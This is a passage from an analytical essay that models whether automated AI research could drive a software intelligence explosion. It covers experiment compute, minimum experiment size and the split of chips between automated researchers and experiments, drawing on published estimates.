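The main reason to multiply experiment compute by A is that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Davidson argues in his Forethought note that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. By the GPT-2 measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, chips that could train one GPT-2 in 2019 could train about 700 models of equal quality in 2026. Davidson thinks it is a mistake to treat experiments as a fixed input, as the argument that compute stops the acceleration does.

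He put the point into an equation in a forum discussion of Whitfill and Wu's paper:

dA/dt = A^φ · F(A·E, A·K)^λ

F is the CES function for research effort, and the equation omits the constants θ and c. Unlike in the multiplier form above, A·E sits inside research effort, next to the automated researchers that A·K supplies. Doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output, so A can move outside it:

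F(A·E, A·K) = A · F(E, K)

dA/dt = A^(φ+λ) · F(E, K)^λ

If hardware is fixed, F(E, K) is constant, so growth accelerates whenever φ + λ exceeds 1, regardless of σ. Whitfill and Wu derived a much stricter condition for σ below 1, that φ alone must exceed 1, because in their equation better software increases the number of researchers but not the number of experiments.

The elasticity still determines the immediate speed-up, which remains 2.6-fold in the illustrative case at ρ = −0.4. But the speed ceiling now rises in proportion to A^λ, so the first tenfold gain in that case takes a little under nine months, and progress is accelerating at the end of it. When experiments needed a fixed amount of compute, the same gain took nearly 18 months and progress was slowing down. Even if σ is zero and the extra researchers bring no immediate speed-up, growth accelerates, and A rises tenfold in 1.9 years.

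The paper's two authors accepted the argument in the discussion, assuming that progress that makes automated researchers cheaper to run also makes experiments cheaper. They added that this would change one of their two estimates of σ, because experiments would have been getting cheaper faster than chip prices suggest.

However, this benefit is easy to count twice. If an economist estimates φ from past data on researchers and physical chips, the estimate will already be higher because experiments came to need less compute over that period. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, this effect contributes γλ, or 0.3, to the measured value. Subtracting it from a measured φ of 0.5 leaves only 0.2 for Davidson's equation, so φ + λ is 0.8 and acceleration can't sustain itself. At ρ = −0.4, the first tenfold gain takes a little over 12 months, and the growth rate falls by 37 percent over that time. When σ = 1,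 this correction cancels Davidson's change and leaves the ordinary Cobb-Douglas condition.

Reductions in the compute needed per experiment are therefore a good argument against a permanent speed ceiling, but a weaker one for an explosion, which depends on what the estimates of φ already include.

### Experiments near the frontier

Davidson anticipates a skeptical reply, which is that cheap experiments on models of a fixed capability are not the ones that matter. Researchers need to know what will work in the largest models, so they need experiments close to that size. Whitfill and Wu give this idea a mathematical form in which the number of useful experiments is x · E/T. The ratio E/T is the number of full-size training runs that the experiment compute could pay for, and x is the number of smaller experiments that can do the work of one full-size run. Better algorithms raise the effective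 compute of experiments and of training runs by the same factor, so A cancels:

(A·E) / (A·T) = E/T

If hardware is fixed, the number of useful experiments is also fixed, and when σ is below 1, the condition for explosive growth is again φ > 1.

One of Davidson's answers is that researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute. This requires x to keep rising, because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, a constant x has no effect on the conditions for an explosion, however large it is. If x rose in proportion to A, the number of experiments would grow just as it does in Davidson's equation. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that the limited data available suggest a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest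 training runs grow. But they don't know whether experiments do. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the frontier, but they can already extrapolate from very small scales, and further research could improve their methods.

Davidson also argues that the skeptical reply wrongly implies that algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world could run has fallen considerably. If these experiments were a true bottleneck, progress should have slowed. This is decent evidence that they were not the main constraint in the past. It is weaker evidence about the future, because an input can become much scarcer without causing trouble if it was plentiful to begin with, and ten years ago the largest training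 run used a tiny part of the world's chips. The number of researchers also grew over the decade, which may have hidden some of the effect.

Another option came up in the forum discussion. A company could stop trying to build more capable models and instead use its better algorithms to train models of the same capability with less and less compute. Experiments at the scale of those models would then need less compute too, and A would no longer cancel. The company would get more and more copies of an equally capable researcher.

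Ord calls this kind of growth an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" and says that models of it don't describe an intelligence explosion. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Davidson similarly suggests that after a period of efficiency gains, the company could have its enormous workforce work on superintelligence, or train its efficient algorithms with far more compute. But if large models do need tests near their own size, the workforce would still have to find the compute for those tests.

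### Different rates for experiments and researchers

Davidson's equation uses a single A for both inputs, although most experiments involve training models and automated research labor mostly involves running them. One participant in the discussion expected efficiency to improve more slowly for experiments than for research labor. Another thought equal rates were at least a better first approximation than assuming that experiments never become more efficient, particularly for experiments that test small changes to a model's architecture or data. The difference between the two inputs may also shrink if more experiments consist of running models to produce data.

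Davidson replied by splitting A into two stocks. A_E is the efficiency of experiments and A_K is the efficiency of running researchers, and each has its own idea-stock exponent:

dA_E/dt = A_E^(φ_E) · F(A_E·E, A_K·K)^λ

dA_K/dt = A_K^(φ_K) · F(A_E·E, A_K·K)^λ

If σ is below 1, the slower-growing stock eventually limits research effort. The condition reached in the discussion was that both φ_E + λ and φ_K + λ must exceed 1, except in the unlikely case that φ_K alone exceeds 1. If σ is above 1, research effort follows the faster-growing stock, and only one of the sums needs to exceed 1.

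The two efficiencies don't have to improve at the same rate, but when σ is below 1, each must pass the test. If φ_K is 0.5, φ_E is 0.3 and λ is 0.6, the sums of λ and φ are 1.1 and 0.9. The efficiency of running researchers improves quickly enough to sustain an acceleration, but the efficiency of experiments doesn't, so growth eventually slows. The same numbers with σ above 1 would produce an explosion.

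Tadepalli estimates a return for efficiency, which is the number of times the supply of automated research labor doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A self-sustaining acceleration needs a return above 1. His central estimate is only slightly higher, at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. His model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of it would prevent such an acceleration. If experiments and labor are complements, the efficiency of experiments would also have to meet a similar condition.

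A forum post from March 2026 keeps a single idea stock but separates its effects. In the notation used here, its equation for a period of constant compute is:

dA/dt = θ · A^(−b) · (A^u · E)^e · (A^v · K)^l

The exponent u describes how much software improvements increase effective experiment compute, and v describes how much they increase the effectiveness of AI researchers. Growth accelerates if e·u + l·v − b exceeds 1. The post calls v probably the most important unknown, because nobody can measure it yet and no other field offers a precedent.

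If e and l add up to at most 1, an acceleration needs at least one input to improve faster than A itself. If software improves both inputs only one for one, so that u and v equal 1, the total can't exceed 1. With e and l at 0.3, u at 1 and no increase in difficulty, v would have to be above 2.3. That could happen if better software makes each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run. The post concludes that an explosion would require parameters that are large by historical standards. However, its equation has no separate term for the help that old ideas give to new research, and a positive term of that kind would make the condition easier to meet.

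In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues separate training efficiency from the efficiency of running models, leaving out experiment compute for simplicity. Progress in each kind of efficiency helps researchers improve the other. This extra feedback could push the total past the threshold when the main loop alone falls short.

They think the extra feedback is weak at present, citing a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly leveled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human labor cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The curve for the agents comes from a single run on one narrow task, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general. Still, it illustrates that better inference efficiency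 helps only if researchers can use the additional work.

### Training compute as a multiplier on capabilities

Compute also acts as a multiplier in a different equation, which describes what AI systems can do instead of how fast researchers find ideas. The conventional form, with C for capabilities, is:

C = A · T

Nobody observes A directly, so researchers usually infer it by dividing some index of capabilities by training compute. A is then the improvement left after accounting for the additional compute. The formula implies that algorithms and training compute can replace each other without limit. A thousandfold rise in A gives a company the same capabilities as a thousand times as many chips.

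Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. While A is below T, better algorithms raise capabilities in proportion, as before. Once A passes T, better algorithms have no further effect, and capabilities stay at T² until training compute grows.

Suppose T is 1,000 in arbitrary units. As A rises from 10 to 1,000, capabilities rise a hundredfold under both formulas. If automated researchers then push A to 10,000, the conventional formula gives another tenfold gain and the alternative gives none. When the company later acquires ten times as much training compute, capabilities under the alternative rise a hundredfold, because there is now enough hardware to use the new algorithms. A software explosion could thus occur in research while barely improving the models. It would also weaken, since more capable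 models help speed up the research.

A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues provides evidence for an effect in this direction, finding that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues report its estimate that the efficiency of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, grew about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. They consider this conclusive evidence against the conventional formula. The finding doesn't support the extreme alternative either, because under that alternative small training runs would eventually stop benefiting from new algorithms.

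The dependence on scale matters for the same paper's calibration, which assumes that a 1 percent rise in A improves capabilities as much as a 1 percent rise in T. Under that assumption, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, must raise research effort by about 15 percent for acceleration to sustain itself. The paper roughly estimates that each point actually raises it by 9 percent. If better algorithms improved capabilities only half as much as additional compute does, the required increase would be about 31 percent.

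Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected their compute to keep growing. That expectation gave them little reason to look for algorithms suited to small training runs, although academic laboratories do this to some extent. A company whose compute stopped growing would have a reason to look for them, a shift in research aims that economists call directed technical change. Rapid progress on fixed hardware would then depend on how many good small-scale algorithms remain undiscovered. The company could at least test them at the scale it planned to use, because its training runs would no longer be growing.

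## A minimum amount of compute for each experiment

In the Cobb-Douglas and multiplier forms, a company can always do research with less compute per researcher, though progress is slower. But some experiments only work above a certain size. A language model with only a few thousand parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) can't write a coherent sentence, so even a very clever researcher can't use it to test a method for improving reasoning.

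The minimum experiment size m is the least compute with which an experiment gives a usable result. Experiment compute E then pays for at most E/m experiments. If each experiment also needs one unit of labor, Jones's equation becomes:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · min(L, E/m)^λ

The term min(L, E/m) is the smaller of L, the number of experiments the staff can handle, and E/m, the number of experiment slots the chips can support. At any moment this is the fixed-proportions case of the CES function, where σ is 0, but m can change over time. The equation is constructed for comparison and is not a published model. The growth times below follow from it and the illustrative values.

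Davidson comes close to it in his Forethought note, where his imagined skeptic argues that a lab can improve its use of compute only up to a point, after which the number of automated researchers writing experiments doesn't matter.

### Filling the slots

Suppose the current staff use half the slots. If automation multiplies the number of researchers by 1,000, the company can run only twice as many experiments, and progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Of every 1,000 researchers, 998 have no experiment to run. Multiplying the number of researchers by a million would give the same 1.5-fold speed-up, whereas the Cobb-Douglas form would give a 63-fold speed-up. For a tenfold speed-up, the company would need about 46 times as many slots as its staff currently use.

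When labor and compute work only in fixed proportions, spare chips are wasted, so a company that minimized its costs would buy exactly as much compute as its staff could use. It would have no spare slots for experiments, so adding researchers would bring no immediate speed-up. Spare slots could still exist if chips arrive in large orders before the company has hired people to use them, or if good researchers are hard to find at any salary. There are no spare slots if staff are already waiting for compute.

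### Too few experiments, or ideas out of reach

In the equation, compute limits how many experiments a company can run but not which ideas it can test. If the company has 100 units of compute a year and every experiment needs 10, it can test ten new ideas each year. It will eventually test any given idea, and sooner if its researchers are good at deciding what to try next.

Minimum sizes may differ between ideas, though. This company can't test an idea that needs 1,000 units unless it saves its entire budget for ten years. The formula E/m gives a tenth of an experiment per year here, which makes sense only if saving up is practical. Extra researchers or better judgment about which ideas are promising don't help.

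How much the untestable ideas matter depends on whether other improvements can replace them. A formula that Cunningham and colleagues use for a related problem, in which AI can improve only one of two algorithms, also works here. Let A₁ be the efficiency of the part of training that only large experiments can improve, and A₂ the efficiency of the rest. If the compute costs of the two parts add up, then:

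1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each part initially accounts for half the cost of training. Unlimited progress on A₂ alone would remove only its half of the cost, so it could at most double A. If the part that needs large experiments accounted for a tenth of the cost, unlimited progress on A₂ could raise A tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues call such a rise in A a growth spurt. It can be fast, but it stalls unless the company also makes progress on the part that needs large experiments.

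### Three paths for the minimum size

Once the slots are full, the growth of A depends on how m changes. If m is fixed, the company runs the same number of experiments every year, and the exponent on A is just φ, or 0.5. After about seven months, when A has risen 2.3-fold, growth falls back to the old pace of tripling every year. The first tenfold rise in A takes about 2.6 years, compared with 2.1 years at the old pace.

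If better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, as Davidson expects, m may fall in proportion to 1/A. The number of slots then grows in proportion to A, the exponent is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and growth accelerates. The initial speed-up is still 1.5-fold, but A now rises tenfold in about 1.2 years. Researchers never become scarce, because their number also grows with A.

Here, we risk counting the benefit of experiments that need less compute twice, once in φ and once in m, only if slots were scarce in the past. If slots were plentiful, an extra slot would have gone unused and added nothing to progress.

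The minimum may also rise, because experiments may have to grow along with the largest training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If m grew that fast while E stayed fixed, the spare slots would disappear within six months, and A would level off at a little under four times its starting value.

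| Path of m | Number of slots | First tenfold rise in A | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/A | Grows with A | 1.2 years | Rising |
| Fixed | Fixed | 2.6 years | Falling |
| Rises 4.1-fold a year | Shrinks | Never | Falls to zero |

The last row is an extreme case, because companies buy chips for experiments as well as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If experiment compute grew at that rate while m grew 4.1-fold, the number of slots would shrink by about 20 percent a year. If all hardware is fixed, training runs can't keep growing for long either, so the rising path becomes the fixed one.

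If m is proportional to A^(−s), then s is 0 for a fixed minimum, 1 for a minimum that falls in proportion to 1/A, and between 0 and 1 for intermediate paths. The exponent on A is then φ + λs, and acceleration sustains itself if s is greater than (1−φ)/λ. With the illustrative values, s must exceed 0.83, so a tenfold rise in A has to cut the minimum by a factor of at least 6.8.

### The extrapolation factor

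Whitfill and Wu set the number of near-frontier experiments at x · E/T, where x is the extrapolation factor. This is a version of the rising path in which m equals T/x. The factor x is 1 if only a full-size run gives a usable result, and 1,000 if researchers can extrapolate accurately from experiments at 1/1,000 of that size.

Better algorithms don't change the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run at once, because the frontier model that the experiments have to resemble improves too. Davidson gives the example of defining a near-frontier experiment as one that uses 1 percent of a lab's compute. By that definition, a lab can never run more than 100 at a time.

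In Whitfill and Wu's example, a company has as much compute for research as for training, so it can run one full-size experiment or 1,000 experiments at 1/1,000 of frontier scale. For a real company, the number of experiments depends on E/T, the ratio of research compute to training compute, and the available figures for that ratio differ widely. Whitfill and Wu rely on a report by The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, which gives 333 experiments at 1/1,000 scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, which gives 9,000.

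The 27-fold gap probably comes from different definitions of training, since the higher estimate counts any training run that didn't directly shape a released model as an experiment. Neither figure shows how large the experiments were. Cunningham and colleagues note that the composition of experiment compute is unclear and ask companies to publish it. Until companies do, outsiders can't tell how many slots a company has or how many are free.

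A one-time tenfold increase in x speeds up progress about fourfold if there are enough researchers to fill the new slots. But on fixed hardware, growth accelerates only if x keeps rising quickly enough as A rises. Since m is T/x, the threshold is the same as above, a 6.8-fold increase in x for each tenfold rise in A.

The historical objection to a low elasticity of substitution is also weaker if the input is near-frontier experiments rather than compute. Davidson made this point in a reply to comments on his Forethought note, though he found the objection compelling against a simple model with compute as the input.

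### Getting more from small experiments

Researchers have several ways to learn more from small tests, and some help a lot. These methods weaken the case for a large minimum experiment size, which assumes that researchers can't learn what they need from such tests.

One option is to screen ideas with small tests before running full-size ones. Suppose a full-size test uses 1,000 units of compute and a small one uses 1. With 11,000 units, a company could give 11 ideas a full-size test. It could instead use the same compute to try 1,000 ideas at small scale and give the ten best a full-size test, examining about 91 times as many ideas.

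Screening ideas with small tests works only if the tests rank them roughly correctly. If an idea looks good at small scale and then fails, the company has wasted one full-size test. Dropping an idea that would have worked at scale is worse, because the company never finds out. Screening therefore eases the shortage of slots, but it also causes the company to miss some good ideas.

Researchers can also save compute by ending unsuccessful experiments early. If nine out of ten experiments fail, and the failures are obvious after a tenth of the run, ending them at that point cuts the average compute per experiment by 81 percent, so the same chips can run about five times as many experiments. Better judgment about what to try could avoid the failures altogether, so the same compute would produce ten times as many successful experiments. These gains don't multiply, because both come from compute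 that would have gone to failed experiments. In the example with half-empty slots, eliminating every failure would raise the immediate speed-up from 1.5-fold to 6-fold, the most this approach can achieve.

Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible, have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, or about 4.4 percent per step. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, two of the most active contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work. They were describing their time, not compute, but their account suggests that choosing ideas better could save a good deal of both.

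The speedrun also shows how much a long series of small experiments can improve a small model. It is weaker evidence about frontier models. METR (2026) warns that AI agents may find good solutions to "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms that leading companies use.

Researchers predict results at larger scales using scaling laws, which are regular patterns in how a model's performance improves with training compute. They train models of several small sizes with each method, fit a curve to the results and extend it. The smaller runs add little compute. If the largest test is at 1/1,000 of frontier scale, adding tests with a tenth and a hundredth of its compute raises the total by 11 percent.

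Predictions from small tests become less reliable the further researchers have to extend the curve. If the advantage of a new method grows as a power of compute and researchers misjudge the exponent by 0.1, their prediction is off by a factor of 1.3 when they extend the curve tenfold, and by a factor of 3.2 when they extend it 100,000-fold. A larger x saves compute by using smaller tests, but it also makes the error from misjudging the exponent larger.

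### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Some of the most important improvements in language models have helped much more at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues investigated the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 by removing individual innovations from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together changed it by less than a factor of ten.

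The switch from LSTMs to Transformers was different because it saved proportionally more compute at a harder performance target. LSTMs are an older type of network that processes text one step at a time, and Transformers are the architecture behind today's language models. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute at an easy target and 1/29 at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold advantage for an early Transformer.

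They also examine a change in how developers divide training compute between model size and data. A 2020 rule, named after its lead author Jared Kaplan, favored larger models. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule increases model size and data equally, and switching to it was worth another factor of 3.7 by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, this change and the previous one make up 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

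They conclude that innovations of this kind are hard to recognize before a company commits a lot of compute. Some algorithms may even make small models worse and large ones better. If so, a company with limited compute might not find the best ideas and couldn't fully benefit from them.

The two historical cases support this conclusion to different degrees. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a small test would have underestimated it. But the advantage was already eightfold in tiny models, large enough that researchers would not have rejected the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues even detected the difference in scaling with models of no more than 29 million parameters, though they already knew which architecture had won.

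The Kaplan rule is a better example of small experiments misleading researchers. The two rules give similar results at the model sizes Kaplan's team tested and diverge only at larger ones. Later work also attributed the error partly to the way the team counted parameters and to its use of a warm-up period of constant length at the start of training. A large staff of careful automated researchers might have caught these mistakes of method without running a larger experiment.

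Small tests can also mislead in other ways. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they studied, the total gain was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7-fold. Researchers who test ideas one at a time can therefore overestimate their combined effect, and testing combinations takes more slots. A fair test also requires careful tuning of settings such as the learning rate. For example, researchers long considered SGD, a simple training method, inferior for Transformers, until a later study found only a very small gap with the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues write that thorough tuning becomes infeasible for much larger models.

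Their own estimates share the weakness of any extrapolation from small experiments. Epoch AI points out that they extend results from runs of at most 10^18 operations to runs of 10^23, a factor of 100,000, and that the dependence on scale might change over that range. It also notes that AI capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than algorithms that need scale. If so, part of software progress doesn't depend on ever larger training runs. But that doesn't mean discovering it takes little compute, because a company still has to train models to learn which data are better.

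### The compute behind known advances

A more direct way to estimate m is to add up the compute that researchers used. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, did this for 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated the total number of operations in each paper's experiments and the hardware's capacity in operations per second. The table gives some of his estimates, with hardware capacity converted to H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of 2022, at his rate of about 1,000 trillion operations per second per chip.

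| Innovation | Year | Total operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer architecture | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | less than 0.1 |
| PTD-P (spreads training across many chips) | 2021 | negligible | about 480 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to compute a key step) | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling rule | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | not given |
| Multi-token prediction (trains models to predict several words at once) | 2024 | 4 × 10^23 | not given |

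The range is too wide for a single m to describe. Multi-token prediction took nearly 10,000 times as much compute as the Transformer, although the Transformer was by far the more important idea. Barnett calculates that about half of the innovations would have been possible with at most the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half with at most eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

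This is good evidence that not every useful idea needs a test near frontier scale. Barnett puts the training runs of 2025's frontier models at roughly 10^25 to 10^26 operations. Even multi-token prediction used at most about 1/26 of that, and the Transformer used at most 1/250,000.

A quarter of the innovations needed almost no total compute. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers don't have to train a model to check that they work. But they may need many chips at once, as PTD-P did, and a company with too few chips can't compensate by running them for longer. Some of these gains are also limited. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, if software already uses half of a chip's capacity, further work can at most double its speed.

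The totals also omit failed attempts that went unpublished and later tests at larger scale, because Barnett counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. This may explain the contrast with Henry Josephson's literature survey for Epoch AI, in which the largest advances took a great deal of compute. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but a company deciding whether to spend a lot of money training one would have wanted larger tests first. Such tests may happen only inside companies, and the list also omits companies' unpublished innovations. On the other hand, researchers who had plenty of compute may have used more than they needed.

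Recent innovations have taken much more compute than earlier ones. Leaving out those that needed almost none, Barnett finds the total compute per innovation has grown 2.5-fold a year. Of the eight innovations on his list from 2024, seven took more than 5 × 10^22 operations, while only one from before 2022 did. If the trend continues, the median in 2028 will be about 10^24 operations, and Barnett thinks limits on compute at that level might slow progress. The figures don't show whether new ideas need this much compute or whether researchers just had more chips.

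### Whether more researchers could raise x

If the extrapolation factor x rises with the number of researchers L, the hard limit disappears and more researchers always help, as in the Cobb-Douglas form. Suppose x is proportional to L^s, because a larger staff designs better small experiments and learns more from each one. With s = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in researchers creates about 32 times as many slots, and the immediate speed-up is 12-fold instead of 1.5-fold. Because the number of researchers grows with A, the exponent on A is again φ + λs, here 0.8, so growth still slows after the jump.

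The limit returns if x has a maximum. Avoiding failed experiments can raise the number of useful ones by at most a fixed factor, and a model too small to show the effect in question is useless no matter how many researchers study it. A company could gain a lot from better experiments for a while and then run out of slots again.

Past trends give a rough estimate of s, assuming the minimum would have risen in step with frontier training runs if researchers hadn't become better at extrapolating. Frontier runs grew 4.1-fold a year while the compute behind published innovations grew 2.5-fold, so x rose about 1.6-fold a year. Barnett cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. These figures imply that s is about 0.44, well below the 0.83 that self-sustaining acceleration requires. At that value, the first tenfold rise in A takes about 1.8 years after the slots fill, and growth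 slows during that time.

But this calculation treats all the compute researchers used as compute they needed. If the true minimum stayed flat and they used more only because they had more, s would be about 1.3, and growth would accelerate. The conclusion therefore depends on whether researchers needed the extra compute, which Barnett's trend also leaves unanswered.

Fixed hardware might also make extrapolation easier. Researchers have had to predict how an idea would perform in training runs that kept getting larger. If T stops growing, they can check their predictions against repeated full-size runs at the same scale, and a large staff could study every discrepancy. Epoch AI likewise thinks automated researchers could plausibly overcome the bottleneck from ideas that depend on scale. The number of full-size runs would still limit how quickly researchers learn.

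*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes measuring how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If they carry over easily, compute may be less of a bottleneck than skeptics think. But the most informative test would be at frontier scale, and only a few organizations have enough compute for a training run that large.

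## Dividing chips between automated researchers and experiments

The results so far hold experiment compute constant while the number of researchers multiplies. But automated researchers also run on chips. If a company's chip supply is fixed, each researcher it adds leaves a little less compute for testing ideas, so the company has to choose how to divide its chips between the two. Tadepalli models only the chips that run researchers and leaves this choice to future research.

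Suppose a company divides a fixed amount of research compute, Q, so that E + K = Q. As before, K supports A · K / c researchers. The best split maximizes dA/dt. Unless the text names a source, the splits and speeds below come from the three equations and the illustrative values, not from a published model.

### The best split under each equation

At the best split, one more chip adds the same amount to research effort in either use. With the Cobb-Douglas weights of γ for experiment compute and 1 − γ for researchers, this means:

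γ/E = (1−γ)/K, so E = γ · Q

With γ = 0.5, experiments get half the chips no matter how good the software becomes. Better software lets each chip run more researchers, but it also makes an extra researcher less valuable, and in this functional form the two effects cancel.

Small mistakes in dividing the chips slow progress only slightly. A company that gives experiments 70 percent of its chips instead of 50 makes progress about 5 percent more slowly. At 90 percent, progress is 26 percent slower, and at 99 percent it is 62 percent slower.

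Sharing chips also lowers the immediate speed-up. Multiplying researchers by 1,000 gave a 7.9-fold speed-up when experiments kept all their compute. If the company used all its research chips for experiments before and now needs half to run the new researchers, the speed-up is about 6.5-fold. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't change, because the split stays the same as A rises.

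In the more general CES form, the best split does depend on A. If γ is 0.5 and the company starts with half its chips in each use, then:

E/K = A^(1−σ)

When σ is below 1, experiments should get a larger share of the chips as software improves. At ρ = −0.4, where σ is about 0.71, they should get 66 percent after A has risen tenfold and 88 percent after it has risen a thousandfold. Reallocating the chips this way raises the ceiling on the speed-up from 2.8 to 4.3, because experiments end up with almost twice the compute they started with. When σ is above 1, researchers should get a larger share instead. In Davidson's version, where better software reduces the compute needed for experiments and for researchers at the same rate, the split doesn't depend on A.

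The multiplier form makes the flow of new ideas proportional to E^δ · K^λ, so experiments should get δ/(δ+λ) of the chips. With λ = 0.6, that is 45 percent if δ is 0.5 and 63 percent if δ is 1. In the Cobb-Douglas form, the share for experiments is also compute's exponent divided by the sum of the two exponents, so the split is the same if the exponents are.

A minimum experiment size leads to a more lopsided result. Each experiment uses m units of compute for the run and c/A units for the researcher who handles it. The company should buy the two in fixed proportion, so that neither stands idle:

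number of experiments = Q / (m + c/A)

experiments' share of chips = m / (m + c/A)

If an experiment and a researcher initially need equal compute, experiments start with half the chips. Their share rises to 91 percent after a tenfold improvement in software and to 99.9 percent after a thousandfold improvement, but the number of experiments can at most double because the compute per experiment, m, stays fixed. If m instead falls in proportion to 1/A, experiments and researchers continue to split the chips evenly, and the number of experiments grows in proportion to A.

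The split also shows how close a company is to self-sustaining acceleration. At the best split, labor's share in the earlier condition for accelerating growth equals the researchers' share of the chips. In the Cobb-Douglas, CES and fixed-minimum forms, growth therefore accelerates only while:

φ + λ · K/Q > 1

With the illustrative values, growth accelerates only while researchers use more than five sixths of the chips. If the minimum size is fixed and researchers start with 95 percent, growth accelerates until A has risen 3.8-fold, when their share drops below five sixths. A company that keeps moving chips from researchers to experiments is then moving away from an explosion, even though it is making the best use of its hardware.

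### What is known about the actual split

The best-documented figures separate final training runs from everything else, rather than automated researchers from experiments. The earlier figure of 10 percent for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development that year. That total combines a reported $3 billion for training with about $2 billion for research. The research figure is partly a guess, because reports gave $1 billion after spreading the cost over "multiple years" and Epoch AI assumed two. The underlying documents, which OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, also relied on projections for the last quarter.

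Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that published accounts before going public. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

Most of the remainder probably went to experiments, but it also covers synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The remainder is a measure of spending. Experiments' share of the calculations is likely to be smaller than their share of spending, because chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run.

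Those figures come from 2024 and 2025, before coding agents used much compute. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new model family, reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI doesn't give the starting or final share. A 100-fold increase means the share started at 1 percent or less, but the final share could be anywhere from a fraction of a percent to most of the total. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on this kind of inference and assume that it is still a small part of research spending.

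Later figures show heavy use of agents, but not how chips are divided between agents and experiments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. These prices may be well above the cost of running the chips, and OpenAI doesn't publish researchers' total inference use.

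Better software moves chips toward researchers if σ is above 1, but the 100-fold rise is not evidence that it is. The equations assume that AI can already do all the research, whereas in early 2026 agents were taking over tasks that they had previously been unable to do. That would increase their share of compute at any value of σ.

The rise also didn't have to take compute away from experiments. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If research compute triples too, a company that had used all of it for experiments could give 30 percent to agents and still double its experiment compute. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though it notes that available compute had also grown. Once the supply of chips stops growing, giving more compute to agents means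 giving less to experiments.

### What a compute cut does before and after automation

Before automation, a cut in research compute reduces only experiments, because human researchers don't run on chips, but after automation it also reduces the number of researchers. Under Cobb-Douglas, a fivefold cut therefore slows progress by a factor of 5^(γλ) with human researchers and 5^λ with automated ones. With the illustrative values, those factors are 1.6 and 2.6.

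Each factor applies at every level of A, so any given rise in A takes that many times as long. With automated researchers, the tenfold rise that took about 4 months in the Cobb-Douglas case would take more than 10 months.

| Equation | Experiments' best share of chips | Slowdown from a fivefold cut, human researchers | Slowdown from a fivefold cut, automated researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | 50% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
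| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 50%, rising with A | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Multiplier, δ = 0.5 | 45% | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed minimum experiment size | Approaches 100% | 1.7 | 2.6 |

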